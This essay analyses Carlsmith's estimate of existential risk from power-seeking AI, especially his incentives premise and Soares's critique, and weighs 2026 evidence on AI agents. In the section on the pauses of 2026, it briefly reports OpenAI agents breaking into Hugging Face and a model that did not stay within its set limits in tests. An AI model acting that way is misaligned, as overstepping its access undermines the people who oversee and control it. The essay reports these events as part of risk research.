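In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith was sympathetic but asked whether this kind of planning would be enough to give a system reasons to seek power. He could imagine "sphexish" systems, which follow rigid routines like an insect's and whose planning is too brittle or too specialized to carry over to other fields. In another of his examples, one system produces a design in a single pass, aiming only for a high rating from a second system that predicts whether the design will work. The design might be very good even though the first system has no further aims in the world.

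Soares answered that a system able to produce working plans would already be at least close to the dangerous kind. He also thought that anyone who could reliably give it such a limited goal would have solved the hard part of alignment. He accepted that if there was a sphexish way to build world-saving technology, it should immediately become the top priority, but he didn't expect it to be feasible.

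This disagreement is about whether non-APS systems could do the work, which is also the subject of the incentives premise. Soares's 100% is therefore a confident answer to that question and doesn't show that the question is trivial.

Soares's view of strategic awareness makes the 100% harder to defend. He thought that if people did use AI to end the period of greatest danger, the odds were about even that the systems they used would be strategically aware. A planner without strategic awareness is a non-APS system, so he was allowing that a non-APS system might do the most important job. Other jobs might still create strong incentives for APS systems, but near-certainty seems too high for someone who takes that possibility so seriously. However, he wasn't using Carlsmith's definition. He had in mind any AI that could reason deeply enough to invent extremely dangerous technology, and he warned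 that this difference might explain some of their apparent disagreement.

Soares also wondered whether Carlsmith was placing hope in systems that defer to people in some deep and lasting way. Carlsmith said this played no part in his figure for incentives. A system that behaved like a perfect butler would still make plans and understand its situation, so it would be a well-behaved APS system.

### Where the incentives went

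An argument that leaves out the incentives premise still depends on incentives, because the premise about alignment difficulty requires that badly aligned systems still look attractive to deploy. Soares expected developers to deploy them under pressure, and wrote that "the AI doesn't need to look all that superficially good". In one of his scenarios, a government already has a copy of the system and is using it recklessly, so the original developers decide that releasing their own version is the lesser risk. Carlsmith found this easy to imagine, but he expected much more alarm than Soares did if developers saw a system planning to kill people, and long delays before anyone used new systems on a large scale.

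The algebra behind Carlsmith's two versions gives an idea of what Soares's 95% for alignment difficulty takes for granted. On Carlsmith's figures, the probability of alignment difficulty is only about 15% in futures without strong incentives. Suppose Soares accepted that and was certain of alignment difficulty in all the other futures. If p is the probability of strong incentives, then

0.95 = p + 0.15 × (1 − p),

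which makes p about 94%. With anything less than certainty in the other futures, p would have to be higher still. Soares could reject the 15%, since he thinks people will deploy systems that look bad. But the pressures he describes are themselves incentives, so it would be strange for him to expect them in futures where incentives are weak.

His other two figures have much less to do with demand. He gave feasibility 85% partly because experts could name specific technical obstacles fifteen years earlier and nobody could any longer. He gave catastrophe 95% because he expected people to get few warnings and to waste any they got. He thought warnings would be rare because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everybody.

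### How much the total depends on incentives

With Carlsmith's other five figures unchanged, his total is about 6.4% multiplied by the probability of strong incentives.

| Incentives figure | Who gave it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Soares, AI experts 2 and 8 | 6.4% |
| 90% | Kokotajlo, Lifland, the superforecasters' final median | 5.8% |
| 80% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 65% | Levinstein | 4.2% |
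| 50% | Nanda and both anonymous reviewers | 3.2% |
| 30% | AI expert 5 | 1.9% |
| 20% | Thorstad, non-expert 8 | 1.3% |

Lowering Carlsmith's 80% estimate for incentives can change the total probability more than raising it to 100% can. Combining AI expert 5's estimate for incentives with Carlsmith's other estimates gives a total more than 60% lower than Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, the third premise, assumes strong incentives. Deleting the second premise would make the third cover futures with weak incentives too, so the 40% would have to be re-estimated. Crossing out the 80% and multiplying the rest gives 6.4%, but that sets the second premise to 100% instead of deleting it, and so treats badly aligned systems as equally tempting whether or not there is much reason to build them.

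Carlsmith's figures allow a better estimate. He gives a 13% chance that APS systems are feasible and the incentives are weak. In those futures the implied chance of alignment difficulty is 15%, and his last three premises multiply to 24.7%. If those last three figures also held when incentives were weak, which is probably too pessimistic, these futures would add

0.13 × 0.15 × 0.247 ≈ 0.5%

to the 5.1%, for a total of about 5.6%.

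Carlsmith's three-premise version comes to 4.6%, which is inconsistent with his six-premise total of 5.1%. Whenever all six premises are true, the three are too, so the three-premise total can't be smaller. The error arises because he gives 20% to everything from deployment to catastrophe, when his earlier figures imply at least 22.6%. He regards differences this small as noise, but this one shows how easy it is to get a conditional probability slightly wrong after changing what it assumes, even when trying to keep the versions consistent.

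### The multiple-stage fallacy

A redundant premise would be an especially clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a list of stages. They don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept his original view of Trump at each stage instead of imagining how it would change if Trump won all the earlier ones.

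Anna could make the same mistake by saying "given feasibility" but still answering with her original 50%. Her joint probability would then be 30%, not 45%. To avoid this, she would have to imagine that developers had made APS systems affordable, and then consider what that suggests about their reasons for doing so.

Reluctance to give extreme answers matters most if the premise really is redundant, because the correct figure would then be 100%. Someone who wrote 80% out of modesty would cut the overall probability by a fifth for no reason.

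As a rule of thumb, Soares suggested that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 50% for each stage, so a list of n stages gives about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. But Carlsmith's 80% for incentives is the second-highest of his six figures, so any bias from the method probably came mostly from the others. Similarly, raising the superforecasters' 90% for incentives to 100% would close almost none of the gap between the product of their final medians and their direct estimate of the total.

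Soares correctly predicted that his own six probabilities would multiply to less than 77%; they came to 69%. His 100% for incentives did not lower the product. However, he gave alignment difficulty 95% when he assumed only feasibility and 90% when he also assumed incentives. If he was certain of incentives, the two should have been equal. So his total seems to have been lower with the extra premise, even though he did not doubt the premise itself.

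Soares was also unimpressed by Carlsmith's restatement of the premises as good news. It treats each false premise as a separate way for humanity to be safe, and weak incentives are one of them. If a modest forecaster gives each of six ways a 50% chance, the probability that at least one works is 63 in 64. The restatement is therefore biased toward safety, as the original premises are, and Soares thought a fairer check would list the things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith said he had mainly meant to address a different problem, people's habit of giving low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them.

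Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought it right to split up such a prediction, provided the splits are really there. Kaufman similarly defended estimating in stages. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and he thinks this works far better than guessing the final number directly. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, one of which was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work.

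By Carlsmith's test, incentives should be a separate premise from feasibility, because different discoveries would change the estimates for each. A cheaper way to train planners would make APS systems more feasible. If a collection of narrow tools beat the best planners at drug research, the incentives to build APS systems would weaken but their feasibility would not change.

### Building them anyway

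Yudkowsky's point about other routes also applies here. Even if APS systems were a poor way to get useful work done, someone might build them for other reasons, such as scientific curiosity or national prestige.

How likely someone is to build an APS system just to see what happens depends a lot on the cost. Very few people can afford to at $10 billion, but a graduate student can if the cost falls to $10,000. Feasibility might therefore be enough to get APS systems built long before 2070, even in a world that had little use for them.

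Soares said that some catastrophes would fall outside the premises, and he was thinking mostly of developers who deploy a dangerous system unintentionally. Carlsmith's main candidates were futures where the incentives were too weak to satisfy his premise, and ones where alignment was easy but people failed anyway. He didn't think these made up close to half of the risk.

His figures support him on futures with weak incentives. These futures have a combined probability of 13%, so about 40% of them would have to end in catastrophe to add as much risk as the 5.1% from the main argument. That is about four times the 10% rate his figures imply for futures with strong incentives.

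## What AI developers have built since 2021

In 2021 Carlsmith had to guess what developers would do once they could build systems that plan. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, now build agents, which take a goal from a person and carry out many steps to reach it, such as writing a program, running it and fixing errors. Their current systems are better evidence about incentives than the systems of 2021 were, because the companies can now choose between agents and simpler systems.

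### Agents inside the laboratories

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own measurements, it already had a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So developers are trying to build AI that can plan, but Carlsmith's 80% is his estimate of how likely strong incentives to build power-seeking-capable AI are, not of whether anyone would try.

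OpenAI also measured how much its own researchers use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. OpenAI's second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reported that in October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000. List prices probably overstate what the agents cost OpenAI. Still, computing power limits how fast the company can do research, so it is unlikely to let its staff quadruple the amount they use on agents in two months unless it thinks the agents are worth it.

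OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, and people might give up less if they had to choose which colleagues to lose. The answers also don't measure how agents compare with non-APS systems, which the incentives premise depends on.

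A smaller poll comes closer to that comparison. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes 2023 to 2025 as the company's chatbot period, when people copied short pieces of code out of a conversation, and dates coding agents from 2025. So the older model in the poll was probably closer to a tool that answers questions. But it was also less capable in general, so the preference can't be due to agency alone.

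The agents still fail often. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. As Infobae notes, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

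Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI performs (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, 2026). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calculated the 26% from internal messages and documents, so the figure depends on how accurately these describe who did what. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

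### Agents that customers pay for

Laboratories might favour agents because their staff enjoy building them, so customers' choices are a useful check. But most of the figures on customers also come from companies that sell agents.

In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index classified 77% of business use of Claude through its API as automation, meaning that the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The share on Claude's website and app was about 50%. This shows that businesses want to delegate, but not that the work they delegate requires planning. A firm that automatically translates its product manuals is also delegating, and translation was one of Carlsmith's examples of work that doesn't seem to need planning.

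In late 2025, Anthropic and a research firm, Material, surveyed more than 500 technical leaders about their organisations. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* says that 57% of the organisations were using agents for work beyond chat and single-step automation. The share among all firms may well be lower, because Anthropic has an interest in a high number and engineering leaders are probably keener on agents than the average manager.

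Recorded behaviour is harder to inflate than survey answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers store their work, or about 2.6 million changes a week. The count doesn't measure how good the changes were, but programmers evidently use agents on a large scale.

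OpenAI describes its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as a model "for your hardest projects" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). One of the tests it uses to promote the model is Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work with many steps. Astra scored 5.2 points higher on it than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). If agents keep getting cheaper this quickly, they may become the cheapest option for some jobs that simpler systems could also do.

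### Which of Carlsmith's routes the record supports

Carlsmith expected APS systems because they would be useful, available techniques would produce them, or their properties would appear as by-products. The record most clearly supports the first reason, but mainly for planning. An agent on a four-hour task has to decide what to try first and what to do when that fails, which counts as planning under Carlsmith's definition even though a person set the goal.

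So far the agents mostly plan within tasks that people have chosen. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up very little of it. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Garfinkel looked to models that improve with more "time to think" for evidence on planning as a by-product. Developers have since built models that reason at length before they answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI really wants you to use ChatGPT as a research collaborator* (2026) describes GPT-5.2, for example, as following long chains of reasoning and checking its own results. But developers deliberately trained such models to reason, so it is hard to tell whether planning would have appeared anyway. The models are therefore better evidence that planning is useful than that it appears as a by-product.

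Customers have less reason to pay for strategic knowledge. A company that wants an agent to repair its payroll software would presumably pay as much for one trained without any text about coups or hostile takeovers. The agent's training includes such text because developers adapt one broadly trained model to many jobs. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra drafts legal papers and financial tables, and has simulated a car's suspension on a mountain road. Removing such a model's knowledge about power would take extra work that most of these customers haven't asked for.

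Carlsmith suggested in a footnote that GPT-3, which OpenAI trained broadly and then fine-tuned, might be an early sign that available techniques would lead developers toward power-seeking-capable AI. Some buyers, such as a general or a corporate negotiator, might want strategic knowledge for its own sake, but the figures on coding and office work provide little evidence about such buyers.

In the everyday sense of "incentives", there is therefore good evidence that developers have incentives to build capable planners, but much less that they have incentives to build strategically aware ones. In Carlsmith's broad sense, the record supports the premise even if customers want only the planning.

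### Specialised tools and Bengio's alternative

Specialised systems are still in use. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* (2026) describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which scientists used coding agents on ageing research software. One program, MHCflurry, predicts which targets immune cells will recognise, a narrow task much like those of the protein classifiers Carlsmith mentioned. In 2026, researchers thought it worth having agents convert about 10,000 lines of its code. In another project, agents rewrote STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic material to places in a genome. On one kind of fragment, the new version gave the same result as the old one in 99.8% of cases.

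People would not have preserved these tools if agents were better at everything, but the same projects show that scientists also had a use for agents. TechRadar reports that researchers in chemistry and biology similarly pair general language models with tools such as protein structure predictors. This combination resembles Drexler's services, but like Carlsmith's company made of modules, it counts against the premise only if people do all the planning.

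For now, people still do much of the work. The agents in the eight projects finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their output was scientifically correct, so a good deal of the effort went into checking it.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, has proposed a more radical alternative called "Scientist AI" (2025), a non-agentic system meant to understand and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Стандарт's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* (2026) reports that Bengio wants an alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error and rewards it for success. He thinks this method encourages systems to pursue their goals regardless of the damage.

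Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware* reports that Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) in September 2026. So Carlsmith was right that the danger of planning systems can lead people to fund alternatives. But the sum is small compared with what developers spend on agents. A thousand researchers each using agents at OpenAI's median rate for October would spend US$216 million in 90 days at list prices.

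The first planned use of Scientist AI also depends on agents. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes this use as a system that would monitor the models companies already run, evaluate what they do and block them if necessary. A company with no agents has little need for such a system. If the system works, agents become safer to use, so companies could want more of them.

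Bengio hopes to use Scientist AI later to speed up scientific discovery, where it would compete with agents. If it could do drug research as well and as cheaply as they can, companies would have a much weaker reason to build planning agents for that work. No one has yet shown that it can. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), Bengio wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, so he presumably doesn't expect the market to prefer Scientist AI on its own.

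### What the pauses of 2026 changed

The events of 2026 are a modest test of Carlsmith's suggestion that risk might turn developers towards non-APS systems.

In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security and monitoring. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, then its most advanced line of models, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments.

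OpenAI published what happened to its computing power in the following week. Among the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the amount going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. If A is what Astra had before and B is what the other models had, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had about a quarter of this computing power, and the total fell by only about 2%. (Astra's share had presumably already shrunk because of the July pause.)

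OpenAI's researchers thus turned to other systems, as Carlsmith suggested, but apparently to systems of the same kind. They moved to models outside the restrictions and kept training them by reinforcement learning, the method Bengio wants to replace. That may be the natural response when a rule applies to one model and developers can use the computing power on another.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in September, after further incidents with its agents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on the planned October date.

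The new model was another agent. InfoCity reports that it was the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The pauses and the shelved release changed the timing and the safeguards, but there is no sign that they changed the kind of system OpenAI wanted to sell.

The working time OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the July incident. This was a real response to risk, but its aim was to make agents safe enough to use. OpenAI also argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and help defend against dangerous AI agents. If developers believe this, the danger of agents gives them another reason to build agents, the opposite of what Carlsmith suggested.

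Other proposals for restraint have mostly been about speed too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, but has kept its target of an automated researcher by 2028.

A few months may be too short a test. Designing a new kind of system takes years, and developers might look harder for one after a much worse accident or under a strict liability law. The pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, but not what it would do if agents stayed unsafe for a decade.

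### Whether today's agents are APS systems

All this evidence concerns the systems of 2026, and people can reasonably dispute whether any of them meets all three of Carlsmith's conditions. Planning is the easiest condition to grant, while advanced capability is harder. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area of research it measured, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models. But advanced capability in a single field, such as hacking, would be enough to meet that condition, and InfoCity reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "critical" in cybersecurity.

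Strategic awareness is the most disputable property. Today's models can discuss at length what a company could do with more computing power, but Carlsmith's definition also requires an agent to use that knowledge in making its own plans, and good answers to questions don't show that it does.

If today's agents fall short of APS, the record shows strong incentives to build systems close to it. Those incentives probably extend to APS systems, since a customer who pays for an agent that can work alone for four hours would probably pay more for one that can work alone for a month. But companies may find that they can get nearly all the value from agents that never consider power, and stop before building APS systems.

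The 2070 deadline is also 44 years away, so present incentives are better evidence about the next few years than about the whole period. Enthusiasm for nuclear power in the United States faded in much less time, and a cheaper non-agentic method could appear in any decade before the deadline.

Even if the premise proves true, that won't show that 80% was a bad estimate, since a good forecaster's 80% claims should come true four times out of five. Suppose someone can't decide whether 80% or 95% was the better figure and gives each an even chance. If strong incentives do appear, the probability that 95% was the better figure rises only to

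0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.
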